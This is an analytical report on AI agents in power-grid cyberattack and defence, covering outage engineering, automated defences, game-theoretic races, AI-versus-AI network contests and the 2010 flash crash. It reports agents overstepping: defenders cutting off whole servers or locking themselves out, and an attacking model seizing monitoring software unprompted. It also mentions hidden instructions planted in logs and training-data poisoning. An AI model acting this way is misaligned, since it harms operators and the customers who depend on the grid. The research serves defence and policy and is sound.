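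### Causing an outage

An attacker who controls a utility's computers can open breakers. To cause an outage of a chosen size, the attacker must also solve the engineering problem of opening enough of the right ones. Neither AISI's ranges nor the Frenos tests measure whether an AI agent can do that on a working grid.

Causing a small outage may require only fairly simple engineering. The 2015 attackers switched off distribution substations one after another, cutting power to the customers connected to them. An AI agent with the same access could presumably do this too, since the control software is designed to make switching easy. This is an inference from what agents can do elsewhere, and nobody has publicly demonstrated it.

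To cause a larger outage, attackers must know how power will move after each disconnection. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which one of the world's leading hacking organisations attacks American utilities. The attack cuts off three to five gigawatts (GW) of demand, and about a million customers lose power, more than four times as many as in Ukraine in 2015.

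Even losing 4 GW of demand would not necessarily set off a wider collapse. At the ratio of power imbalance to frequency change that investigators measured on the Eastern Interconnection in 2003, it would raise the frequency by only about 0.12 hertz. Local overloads or high voltage would be more likely to cause a cascade. These depend on where the attack happens and how heavily loaded the lines are at the time, so an attacker would need a good model of the grid, with recent data, to predict them.

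Agents also rely on trial and error, a weakness that the cyber ranges may hide. The Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy by experimenting, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used about 73 million tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes). A failed experiment only wastes time in a simulated network that nobody is watching, but on a live grid it might trip a breaker and alert the operators, or start the blackout early. An attacker could rehearse on a replica instead, but would first have to find out what equipment the utility has and how engineers have set it up.

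A government's aims might make the task easier. In the million-customer scenario, the attacker wants an option it can activate quickly in a geopolitical crisis to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. This doesn't require collapsing a whole interconnection, though the attacker does need some control over the size of the outage.

### Keeping the power off

No public test shows an AI agent sustaining a blackout on a real grid, and human hackers haven't sustained one for more than a few hours. Blackouts are hard to sustain because engineers can do part of the restoration outside the computer network. They can disconnect compromised systems, send crews to substations and operate breakers by hand, as they did in Ukraine. An agent that still controls the utility's software can obstruct them only where the equipment depends on that software.

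GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers two ways around this. An attacker could physically damage equipment that is hard to replace, or could trigger a cascade and then keep interfering with the recovery. Physical damage would last without further hacking, but protective relays exist partly to prevent it, and the attempt to disable relays near Kyiv failed. To keep interfering, an attacker would have to maintain hidden access while engineers searched hard for it. AI agents might be good at this because they can work around the clock and change methods when one stops working, but Irregular's results on evasion suggest that agents have improved least at hiding.

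### Could agents coordinate a national blackout?

A simple calculation shows how far the week-long, $100 billion blackout that GovAI analysed is from the 2015 attack:

100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours without power

225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours without power

The first figure is about 12,000 times the second, consistent with GovAI's estimate of four orders of magnitude. The comparison is rough because one customer may be a whole household and six hours was the longest outage in 2015, not the average.

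Agents clearly ease part of the main limit that GovAI identified, the difficulty of coordinating attacks on many targets at once. Training a skilled hacker takes years, but a state can start another copy of an agent as soon as it has the computing power. Thirty runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would total about $5,000. Attacks on real utilities would cost more, but probably not enough to stop a government.

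Cheap copies also let an attacker prepare spare targets. Suppose a plan requires 20 substations to go dark at once and each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of working. With exactly 20 targets, every attempt must work, so the plan would succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. With 30 targets, any 20 would be enough, and the plan would succeed more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An older blackout scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's also included spare targets. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the attackers in it needed to take down only 10 per cent of the generators they had targeted.

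But the calculation assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. Attempts by copies of one agent probably wouldn't, because the copies would tend to use similar methods and leave similar traces. If one utility noticed an intruder and warned the others in time, an attacker could lose all 30 targets at once. This defense depends on how quickly utilities share warnings. Some years ago, the Council on Foreign Relations described industry-wide efforts to do so as "in their infancy".

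Some of the work would also remain hard to copy from one target to the next, because each utility has its own mix of equipment and attackers need to study what will happen when each additional target disconnects. A synchronised attack also has to be timed across all the targets. An agent that takes 5 hours on one run and 15 on another can still be useful for stealing data, but it is hard to fit into a synchronised attack unless it finishes the preparation early and waits undetected. Agents are likely to reduce the number of people a large campaign needs well before they can run one alone. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that future systems could conduct entire attacks at machine speed and scale, but the systems in published OT tests fall well short of that.

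GovAI considers attacks costing $10 billion a more useful threshold than the $100 billion scenario for deciding when AI companies should adopt costly, specific precautions. It considers the larger scenario a poor basis because a model that enabled unskilled attackers to carry out such an attack would probably pose worse dangers in other fields, and the most capable states may already be able to do it without AI. If cost is proportional to the number of people affected and how long they lose power, a $10 billion attack would leave 10 million people without power for a week or 70 million for a day. That would still be more than a thousand times the size of the 2015 attack.

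In a crisis, AI's effect on preparation time may matter more than its effect on the maximum size of an attack. A state that needs months to get into a rival's grid has to do so in peacetime, a practice known as pre-positioning, which gives the rival months to find the intruder. If AI agents could do this work in days, a government could start after a crisis had begun. Zero Energy suggests that this may already be possible for some IT networks. For OT, the best public evidence is three successful runs on an undefended simulation.

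## How much of grid defence already runs without people?

Electrical protection on a grid already runs without people, but defence against hackers mostly does not. Many utilities use software to look for intruders on their networks, and people usually decide how to respond to its alarms. No utility is publicly known to let an AI agent open a breaker or cut off a substation on its own. Researchers have built parts of a system that could do this and have tested them on replica substations, simulated grids and ordinary computer networks.

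### Three layers of defence

| Layer | What sets it off | What it does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical protection | A reading crosses a preset limit | Disconnects equipment or sheds load | Choose the settings in advance |
| Special protection schemes | A failure that engineers have studied | Changes generation, demand or the layout of the grid | Write the plan in advance |
| Cyber defence | Signs of an intruder on a computer network | Raises an alarm or blocks the intruder | Investigate, and usually choose the response |

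Relays and automatic load shedding already act in milliseconds without anyone's approval, so Stockton thinks AI-directed defences would merely extend a common practice. But engineers can work out beforehand what a relay will do. An AI agent chooses among many actions, using data that an intruder may have altered, and nobody can check all its possible choices in advance.

Special protection schemes act on larger parts of the grid. Hossain-McKenzie, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) explain in *Harmonized Automatic Relay Mitigation of Nefarious Intentional Events (HARMONIE)* that engineers simulate possible failures, find the ones that would push the grid past its limits and pair each with a correction. If a particular line fails, for example, the scheme might immediately reduce the output of a particular power station. One American laboratory has built a prototype that adjusts a scheme's settings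 to recent conditions, but people still design the scheme. These schemes work well for failures that engineers foresaw, but a hacker may cause a combination of failures that nobody simulated.

Cyber defence is the part of grid defence that depends most on people. In *Validation and Measuring Automated Response (VMAR)*, Foster and Haile (2018) noted that software could already block suspicious addresses automatically on office networks, but that this was not yet emerging in operational technology (OT).

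### HARMONIE: is it a hack, a fault or both?

Sandia National Laboratories, a U.S. government research centre, designed HARMONIE for disturbances that fit no prepared plan. It works in three steps:

1. Software collects messages from the grid's communication network, along with electrical measurements such as voltage and current.
2. A neural network examines about half a minute of this data and estimates whether it contains a cyber disturbance and whether it contains a physical one. The two answers give four possible results: normal, cyber, physical or both.
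3. The system chooses a response to match. It might shed load, send communications around a compromised substation, or have relays check one another's readings.

Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues tested the classifier on a small emulated grid, using 600 samples. Of these, 444 were normal, and the rest contained a flood of network traffic, a line outage or both. The classifier made no errors on the samples held out from training. The researchers warned against reading too much into this result, since they had little data and no independent test set.

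The sample size supports their caution. Each held-back set included about 89 normal samples, so even with no errors, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, a system that checked consecutive 32-second samples around the clock would raise about 90 false alarms a day.

In a test on a larger model grid, an attacker used one substation to send slightly false measurements chosen to pass the usual checks for bad data. The detection software did not work properly with the grid simulator and the team ran out of time to fix it, so they assumed that detection had succeeded and tested only the response. HARMONIE isolated the compromised substation and rerouted communications. The team did not try the neural network on this attack, so the test did not show that HARMONIE could both detect and respond to it.

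In a simpler test, the relay check excluded one relay that was reporting false readings. Each relay compared the others' reports with its own value and ignored any that differed by more than 10 per cent. An attacker who controlled most of the relays in a group could presumably defeat the check.

Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues also raise a problem that matters for any contest between agents. They trained their neural network on disturbances that nobody was responding to. Once a defender starts changing the grid, the data may look unlike anything in the training set, and the network may misread it.

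### Idaho's prepared responses

Idaho National Laboratory tested a more predictable approach, in which people write the responses in advance and machines carry them out. The work was part of CES-21, a $33 million Californian research programme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and included the state's three largest investor-owned utilities. *Cyberdefenses put to test at computer speed* (Behr, 2017) describes the replica California substation that the laboratory built in the desert for the tests.

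Computers in a substation tend to exchange the same kinds of messages with the same partners, so unusual traffic stands out more than it would in an office. The Idaho system was designed to compare unusual behaviour with a machine-readable library of known threats. An entry in the library can include a response, such as ending an unknown remote connection or blocking the channel it uses.

Foster and Haile report that the prototype covered signs of several real attacks, including the 2016 malware attack that opened breakers near Kyiv. They also measured delays on three substation set-ups, because a security program that delays an urgent command could cause harm. The Department of Energy's *Validation and Measuring Automated Response* describes tests of six response systems on four utility testbeds and concludes that automated response in OT is feasible.

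As the programme neared its end, the laboratory's project manager said it would not produce the full automated response, according to *DOE, utilities seek the ultimate shield against hackers* (Behr, 2019). CES-21's *Researching the Next Generation of Automated Threat Response* had promised only a foundation for vendors and utilities, not a production-level system. One of the tools the team released displays a hacking campaign as a map of linked icons, which could cut some investigations from days to hours but does not replace human analysts.

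A library of known threats also would not cover tools that attackers build themselves, as the newest attacking models did in the British government's tests. The Idaho system might still detect the unusual traffic, but it would have no suitable response prepared.

### Agents that learn to run a grid

Other researchers train agents to operate the grid itself. The French transmission operator RTE started a series of contests for this, called Learning to Run a Power Network, according to *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agents use reinforcement learning. They try actions in a simulator, receive a score and gradually learn to choose actions that score well.

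At each step, the agent receives data on how heavily loaded the lines are. It can redirect power at little cost by switching lines or changing how they connect inside a substation, or it can order power stations to change their output. Lines that stay overloaded disconnect, which can start a cascade. The agent must keep the grid running through changing demand and unexpected failures.

These agents are fast enough to be useful. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reports their decision times in milliseconds, while overloads often take minutes to become dangerous. Such an agent might have helped with the overloaded lines in Ohio in 2003, but not necessarily with the excess voltage in Spain in 2025.

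Size is a bigger obstacle than speed. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) tests its agents on a model with 14 substations and 20 lines, far smaller than a national grid, and the number of possible layouts grows rapidly with grid size. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) lists safety and performance in unfamiliar conditions among the remaining challenges. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) points out that operators also need to be able to check an agent's recommendations. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (November 2026) still uses the contest's simulated grids.

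### Agents that defend computer networks

The newest tests of defending agents use ordinary computer networks rather than OT. They show that agents can stop attacks, but often by disrupting the network they are protecting.

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) set up 37 virtual machines with simulated users and attacked them with an automated hacking tool for two hours. The defender could switch off a machine or block its traffic, and lost points for both successful intrusions and disruption. A simple program that reacted to every alert stopped the attacker but caused a lot of disruption. The best learning agent did better overall, and five people with experience reading security logs did better still, mainly because they were less easily fooled by false alarms.

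Language models can defend networks more effectively, but also more drastically. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to attack a simulated 30-computer network. It captured 20 of 30 targets when nobody was defending, and none when a defending agent had control of every machine. But the defender stopped it by making all the servers unreachable. A power company that did this to its substations would no longer be able to monitor them from its control room.

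The same team ran two more realistic exercises, on networks of about 15 and 20 computers, in which the defender had all the passwords and a 30-minute head start. In one, the defending agent detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, before it had taken over any machines. In the other, the attacker still won, but took about twelve hours instead of four. A smaller model defending the same network locked itself out in the fourth hour, after disabling password logins on its own machine without setting up another way in. The team ran each pairing only once, so chance may have affected the results.

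One way to limit such mistakes is to put simpler software between the agent and the network. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) let a language model investigate an alarm, but the software carried out the model's decision only if it was correctly formatted and requested an action from an approved list. The system contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials. In four others, the software rejected the model's badly formatted answers, and in one the model decided to do nothing. An attack can therefore continue while the software rejects the model's answers. The software also does not check whether an approved action is wise, and the trials did not measure how often the agents would block harmless activity.

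Another option is to test the agent's conclusions on a digital twin, a software copy of the network. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) reports that a system using this method had a rate of recovery from attacks 18 to 31 percentage points higher than that of leading general-purpose models. For a grid, the copy would have to model the electrical effects of each action as well as the computers.

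### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a detector examines a million harmless events a day on a utility's networks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them. It raises 1,000 false alarms a day, or about one every 86 seconds. If each takes ten minutes to check, the utility needs about 21 people a day working eight-hour shifts to dismiss them. If there are also ten real signs of an attack a day and the detector catches them all, about 1 per cent of its alarms are real.

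Analysts can ignore or postpone a doubtful alarm, but a fully automatic defence acts on it. Even if the software acted on only one false alarm in a thousand, it would interfere with healthy equipment about once a day. If it acted on every alarm, limiting these mistakes to one a year would require a detector that wrongly flagged no more than one event in 365 million.

Requiring two kinds of evidence greatly reduces false alarms. If a network detector and an electrical detector each wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of events, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same event once a day. This is one reason to combine the two kinds of data, as HARMONIE does. In practice the errors may be related, because a storm or a maintenance job can disturb communications and power lines together.

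Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* reports that using language models to prepare data raised another Sandia system's accuracy at detecting threats from 85 to 95 per cent. Even at 95 per cent, a detector that judged a million events a day would make 50,000 mistakes. The team still had to deal with language models' tendency to invent data and had not yet tested the system with a utility.

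### Why utilities hold back

Responding to a false alarm on a grid can cut power. Stockton notes that an accidental blackout could kill hospital patients and lead to lawsuits against the utility and its chief executive. He doubts that many executives would let AI decide, without human input, whose power to cut. Energy companies have told the Department of Energy that they will probably adopt AI that advises operators before AI that controls equipment.

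Old equipment is another reason. Many controllers stay in service for decades, and engineers did not design them to run security software or to cope with extra delays and unexpected messages. Security measures can also hinder defenders. CES-21 produced a method for encrypting commands to substations, but one of its developers told Behr that encryption hides the traffic from the utility as well as from the attacker.

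Fixing a software flaw may require engineers to take equipment out of service, so utilities often wait for a planned outage. This delay is partly an argument for automation, because software could block attacks on a known flaw until engineers can fix it. But the delay also means a defending agent would be protecting equipment with many known weaknesses.

Reliability rules also assume that people are in charge. In North America, utilities must staff their control rooms with certified operators, who have the authority to order load shedding. If an AI agent gave that order, it would be unclear who had exercised the operator's authority.

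### Does speed leave defenders any choice?

Supporters of full automation think people are too slow to defend the grid alone. Andrew Bochman, a strategist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Congress in 2017 that attacks on energy systems could be too fast and widespread for people to react. He compared automated grid defence to Aegis, the U.S. Navy system that can track and shoot down more missiles than a crew could handle by hand. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Stockton quotes, called it "an invitation to disaster" to defend without AI against AI attackers operating at machine speed.

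A ship's missile defence that fires at a false target usually just wastes a missile, but a grid defence that isolates a healthy substation damages the grid it is supposed to protect. Some defensive actions are also more urgent than others. Software may have to block an intruder's connection within seconds, but it does not necessarily need permission to open breakers as well, especially when relays already handle the fastest electrical dangers.

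A defending agent with control of breakers would also be a valuable target, because an intruder who took it over would gain its access to the whole grid. The intruder might not need to break into it. Barbieri and colleagues point out that an attacker can influence the records a defending agent reads, and could hide instructions in them. Stockton adds that someone could tamper with an AI tool's training data so that the tool learned the wrong idea of normal operation. People can be deceived too, but usually by different methods, so if the software and the operator had to agree, an attacker would have to fool both.

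Automation is easiest to justify for quick, limited actions inside the computer network, and hardest to justify for actions that disconnect customers. The boundary is not always clear, because blocking the wrong connection can also stop operators from seeing the state of the grid.

### What utilities use in late 2026

Most utilities that use AI use it for planning and maintenance. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an international survey in which 70 per cent of grid operators used AI to plan or manage equipment but only 23 per cent used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators preferred software that advised them over software that made critical decisions. CSIS describes AI tools in the American electricity sector as still at the pilot stage.

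Automated detection of intruders is more common on the main American grid, according to Stockton, and some utilities use software to help operators sort through the hundreds or thousands of alarms that can follow a major disturbance. Automatic response is still largely a research subject. Sandia is developing an AI system that would choose and carry out responses to combined cyber and physical attacks. *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 page from the U.S. energy laboratory NLR, also lists autonomous response and recovery among the laboratory's research aims.

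AI has more direct control at the edges of the grid. Companies that combine thousands of home batteries, electric cars and thermostats into "virtual power plants" depend heavily on AI because no human team could manage so many devices one by one. Their software can turn appliances down or send power from car batteries back to the grid. Stockton warns that most American states have no mandatory cybersecurity rules for these companies, many of which have little security expertise.

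## What happens when attacking and defending algorithms play against each other?

Nobody has publicly tested AI agents against each other on a realistic model of a national grid, so the evidence comes from mathematical models, contests on ordinary computer networks and simulations of small grids. It suggests that speeding up both sides equally does little to change which agent wins, but leaves people far less time to step in. The network's layout and each agent's range of actions seem to matter at least as much as speed.

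### The contest as a stochastic game

Game theorists would describe such a contest as a stochastic game, in which two players move again and again and chance helps to decide what follows. The game has four parts:

- A state, *s*, describes the situation at one moment, such as which computers the attacker controls, which breakers are open and how heavily loaded the lines are.
- Each side makes a move, *a* for the attacker and *b* for the defender.
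- Each possible next state has a probability, P(next state | *s*, *a*, *b*), which depends on the current state and on both moves.
- Each side receives a payoff, which also depends on the state and the moves.

Each player wants a strategy, meaning a rule for choosing moves in every state, that gives the highest expected total payoff:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the payoff now, r₁ the payoff one move later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An attacker who needs a blackout tonight has a low γ, and one who can wait months has a γ close to 1.

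The same pair of moves by an attacker and a defender can lead to quite different situations. Suppose the attacker controls one substation and tries to reach a second while the defender scans the network. To use invented numbers, the attacker might get through unnoticed 70 per cent of the time, set off an alarm 20 per cent of the time, and crash an old controller the other 10 per cent, so that operators could no longer monitor the substation.

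Good strategies are often partly random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) cites a system at Los Angeles International Airport based on this idea. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a randomised plan and the attacker then chooses the best response.

Researchers have applied such games to grids for more than a decade. *Power Grid Defense Against Malicious Cascading Failure* (2014) models one player trying to cause a cascade and the other trying to limit it, but leaves uncertainty for later work. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Controlled Islanding in the Presence of Adversaries* (2021), the operator can respond to an adversary by splitting the grid into islands.

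### Where the model fits badly

In the simplest stochastic games, both players can see the full state of the game. On a grid, the attacker sees only the parts of the network it has reached, and the defender sees alarms and measurements that the attacker may have altered. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues credit a 2005 paper on intrusion detection with a version in which the defender has only a partial view. Games with partial views are much harder to solve, because each player has to keep track of everything the other might be doing.

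The players may not know each other's payoffs either. Karangelos, Jafari Anarjan and Wehenkel (2023), in *Arbitrating between preventive and corrective cyber-physical risk mitigation*, point out that planners lack the kind of statistics on malicious attackers that they have on ordinary equipment failures. Engineers can estimate how often storms bring down lines, but an attacker looks for the most damaging combination of weaknesses and may create new ones. Most of the research they reviewed assumed one precisely defined attacker, but a real grid planner does not know who will attack.

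In a crisis, the attacker may also want to limit the damage. A state that wants to black out one city as a warning might prefer a failed attack to a blackout across a third of the country. Both sides would lose from the larger blackout, so it would be a mistake to treat every loss for the defender as a gain for the attacker.

A contest over a grid has more than two players, because the control room, neighbouring utilities and thousands of relays also act during it. Relays follow fixed rules, so a modeller can build them into the probabilities, but operators change their plans and rely on the computers that the two agents are fighting over. Karangelos and colleagues note that the demand figures, line limits and equipment status an operator takes as given all arrive through the grid's computer systems.

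### A race in five steps

A much simpler model shows what speed does. The attacker must complete five steps, which it does at an average rate of *m* per hour. Meanwhile, the defender evicts intruders at an average rate of *d* per hour. If both events happen at random moments, the chance that the next event is a step by the attacker is m ÷ (m + d). The attacker wins only if this happens five times in a row:

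chance that the attacker wins = (m ÷ (m + d))⁵

| Situation | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Both sides equally fast | 3% |
| Attacker twice as fast | 13% |
| Both sides a hundred times faster than before | 3% |
| Only the attacker a hundred times faster | 95% |
| Both sides a hundred times faster, but one of the attacker's steps stays slow | 0.06% |

The first three rows show that only the ratio of the two speeds matters. In the fourth, the defender must wait for human approval and the attacker doesn't, so the attacker almost always wins. This is why defenders feel pressure to automate. In the last row, a single step that slows the attacker, such as working out how an unfamiliar substation operates, gives the fast defender plenty of time to evict it.

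Now suppose people also step in at random, on average once an hour, and end the contest when they do. If *h* is their rate, the chance that they act before the contest is over is:

h ÷ (d + h) × [1 − (m ÷ (m + d + h))⁵]

People act in time in about 50 per cent of cases when each agent also works at a rate of one move per hour, but in only about 1 per cent when both agents are a hundred times faster.

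If people always stop the attack when they step in, the slow attacker wins 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the fast one. Speeding up both sides equally therefore makes the attacker about seven times more likely to win, because the defender loses the help it was getting from people.

The race is a simplification, because an evicted attacker can usually try again. An attacker with a 3 per cent chance per attempt would have about an even chance of at least one success in 22 attempts. Those attempts would take about 21 hours in total at the slow speed and about 13 minutes at the fast speed. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but each failure may show the defender how the attacker works.

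### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, by Andrew Lohn of CSET, examines how AI might change nine published arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Several concern the race above. AI helps the defender if it speeds up detecting and expelling intruders more than it speeds up their movement through the network, and it helps the attacker if the reverse is true. Even if AI helps the defender in this way, more attempts could still produce more successful attacks in a given period.

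Attackers could gain most from shorter preparation, which might let a government begin an attack after a crisis has started. However, Lohn points out that speeding up most of a campaign may achieve little if one part stays slow. If five steps take ten hours each and AI makes four of them a hundred times faster, the total falls from 50 hours to about 10, less than a fivefold improvement.

Attackers also need only one route in. Lohn imagines a strong defending agent that blocks a million methods and a weaker attacking agent that can think of only a thousand. If any of the thousand is not among the million, the attacker has a way forward, although a real campaign may need several such gaps.

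Defenders have advantages of their own. They can slow down dangerous actions, for example by requiring a person to approve the deletion of critical files. They can also run large AI models on their own hardware and give those models full access to the network's data. An attacker has to either run a smaller model on a computer it has broken into or exchange data with a model elsewhere, which risks detection.

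Defenders have to keep their systems running while they protect them, and this may matter more on a grid than almost anywhere else. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in 23 hacking contests in which they both attacked and defended. Defending agents patched weaknesses 54.3 per cent of the time, while attacking agents broke in 28.3 per cent of the time. When a successful defence also had to keep services running, the defenders' rate fell to 23.9 per cent, and when it had to prevent every intrusion as well, it fell to 15.2 per cent. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate, but with so few contests, the test could have missed a moderate advantage for either side.

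Lohn names no overall winner because these effects work against each other. AI's effect on speed also has limits. Many individual actions in a computer network already happen so quickly that AI can hardly speed them up, and large AI models are slow by digital standards. Decisions about goals and acceptable risks are slow because people disagree about them. Lohn thinks fear of an adversary's AI may speed up these decisions more than any improvement in the technology.

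Lohn also warns of accidents, especially if organisations hand decisions to agents for their speed rather than their reliability. An attacking agent might hit the wrong target, and a defending agent might shut down something important, either by mistake or because the attacker provoked it.

### AI against AI on computer networks

The best recent tests of one AI agent against another use office-style networks rather than power equipment. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 20 contests on two simulated networks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every contest, imitating one of five known state hacking groups. The defender had a 30-minute head start and was either the same model or a smaller one made by Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work.

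The researchers report that the attacker won all ten contests on the first network, which belonged to a fictional technology company, and none of the ten on the second, which linked a healthcare provider and a government agency. They conclude that the network's layout alone decided the outcome. The first network let an intruder move around freely and still used some default passwords, while firewalls divided the second into separate zones.

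The two networks differed in many ways, so the test cannot show which difference mattered. The scoring also exaggerates the contrast. The attacker took over only two computers in one contest on the first network, and the researchers counted it as a win for the attacker. It also took over two in a contest on the second network, after the defender's session had ended, but they counted that one as a successful defence.

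The amount of damage clearly depended on the defender. On the first network, the attacker took over an average of 4.6 computers when Claude was defending and 9.8 when the smaller model was. On a grid, a difference like that could matter a great deal, even if the attacker wins both times.

In eight of the ten contests on the first network, the attacker took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to control other machines, without being told to. In another contest, the defender detected the intruder within 21 minutes but caused five incidents itself by making overly aggressive security changes. Both results suggest that adding a defending agent, and the powerful tools it needs, creates new risks.

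An earlier exercise on the same network shows how one side's move can help the other. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a defending agent that changed the network's passwords. The monitoring system recorded the agent's commands, and the attacker read the new passwords in those records. The length of one contest is a poor guide to the length of the next, since this one took twelve hours, while Balassone and colleagues found that later contests on the network were settled within two to three hours.

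The earlier study also shows that a defending agent may not be enough. On the study's 30-computer network, an agent that protected only one computer made almost no difference. The attacker captured between 18 and 21 targets, compared with 20 when there was no defender. The study's headline figure, that defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0 and 55 per cent, leaves out these weaker defences.

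### Learning attackers and defenders on simulated grids

Grid simulations include the electrical side, but usually in simplified form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Grid Protection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) used learning agents as attackers to identify which lines most needed protection. The agents worked together over several stages to find the order of line failures that would cause the greatest loss of generation. This kind of simulation can help a utility before a crisis, but it does not show how an attacker would fare against a defender that responds during the attack.

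In *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026), Algikar, Fenu and colleagues tested a defender that adapts as it learns about its opponent. The defender protects the small devices in a virtual power plant, whose operator usually has no map of the local grid because the map belongs to the utility.

The defender makes small, secret changes to the output of some devices and checks whether the expected change in voltage appears at others. If that change is missing or distorted, someone may be tampering with the measurements or commands. After each round, the defender updates its estimate of the attacker's method, aggressiveness and stealth. It then uses a Stackelberg game to choose the next set of changes, and a learning agent adjusts them to current conditions.

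Algikar and colleagues report that the defender detected attacks effectively on two simulated local networks, with 13 and 123 connection points, even though it did not know what kind of attacker it faced. But detection is only part of a contest, and these networks are far smaller than a transmission grid. The simulated attacker also follows a modelled profile, while a state's agent could invent a method that matches none of the profiles.

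An attacker who knows how a defender learns may also be able to predict and exploit its next move. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025) studies the extreme case of a learning defender facing an attacker with full knowledge of the game. No real attacker knows that much, but one that had stolen a copy of the defending agent could practise against that copy as often as it liked.

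In an exercise by Argonne National Laboratory, six teams had to keep computers and power running at an imaginary military base while attacking one another. A power cut of more than ten minutes could have taken critical systems offline. Three of the teams had a prototype defending agent that helped them understand the attacks. This is closer to how a utility might first use an agent, with people still choosing how to respond.

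### RAND's game with many AI operators

Agents could also destabilise a grid without an attacker. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a January 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues simulated a grid on which some operators use AI and others don't.

Some players run power stations and choose how much to generate. The others, called load aggregators, buy power on behalf of customers and choose how much demand to take on. Each player looks after its own costs or revenue, but all incur a heavy penalty if total supply and demand don't match. In each round, the simulation picks one player at random to change its choice, unless a communication failure has cut that player off.

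The player usually picks the option with the best payoff, but sometimes picks a worse one. The chance of picking option *a* is:

exp(T × payoff of a) ÷ sum of exp(T × payoff) over all options

When T is high, the player almost always takes the best option. When T is low, its choices are more random.

The researchers gave AI operators one advantage at a time. In one test, AI operators could consider every possible level of output or demand, while operators without AI could consider only levels close to their current one. In the other tests, AI operators took turns more often, lost communication half as often, or picked the best option more reliably. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting and measured the players' combined welfare.

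Problems arose only with the wider choice of actions. With one or three AI operators of each type, the system reached a good outcome and mostly stayed there. With six or more of each type, a growing number of simulations slid into a much worse equilibrium, a stable situation that the players did not escape. The welfare score in that equilibrium was about −4.5 million, compared with an average of roughly −15,000 with few AI operators.

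Tapia and colleagues think rare mistakes were to blame. An operator with a wide range of possible changes occasionally made a very large one in the wrong direction, and the next player often could not make up for it. Operators with a narrow range also made mistakes, but these were small enough for others to correct. When the researchers restricted the AI operators to small changes too, the system stabilized at about −970,000. The restriction prevented the worst outcome but lost some of the benefit of having a few AI operators with more freedom.

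Giving AI operators more turns did not cause the same slide, but the simulation tests only a limited kind of speed. Players move one at a time and know what everyone else did in the previous round. This prevents them from acting on old information or reacting while another player's change is still taking effect, which is when speed would be most dangerous on a real grid.

The researchers also could not fully reproduce the results of the 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues from which they adapted their model. Both versions had a stable equilibrium far below zero, but the new one also had a better outcome near zero. The researchers suggest that differences in code, starting conditions or settings could be responsible. The worse equilibrium might result from players pursuing their own interests, or from the way the researchers built the simulation.

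The game has no attacker, overloaded lines or cascades, though the researchers propose adding a saboteur in future work. Its results modestly support limiting how large a change a defending agent can make in one move, but they provide little evidence about whether fast agents would make a blackout more likely.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-known case of fast algorithms interacting badly happened in the stock market on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index was briefly down by about 9 per cent for the day and recovered much of the loss within minutes. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

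At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the American stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to account for 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them back and forth to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

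At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price stopped falling and then recovered. The disruption had already spread to individual shares, some of which traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

American prosecutors later charged a London trader who had used a program to place large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but experts disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

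Something similar could happen between two agents on a grid. The selling program treated high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers, when much of the volume came from computers trading with one another. A defending agent might likewise treat missing measurements as a sign of attack and cut more data links, which would make more measurements disappear. The result would be bad even though the agent followed its instructions at every step.

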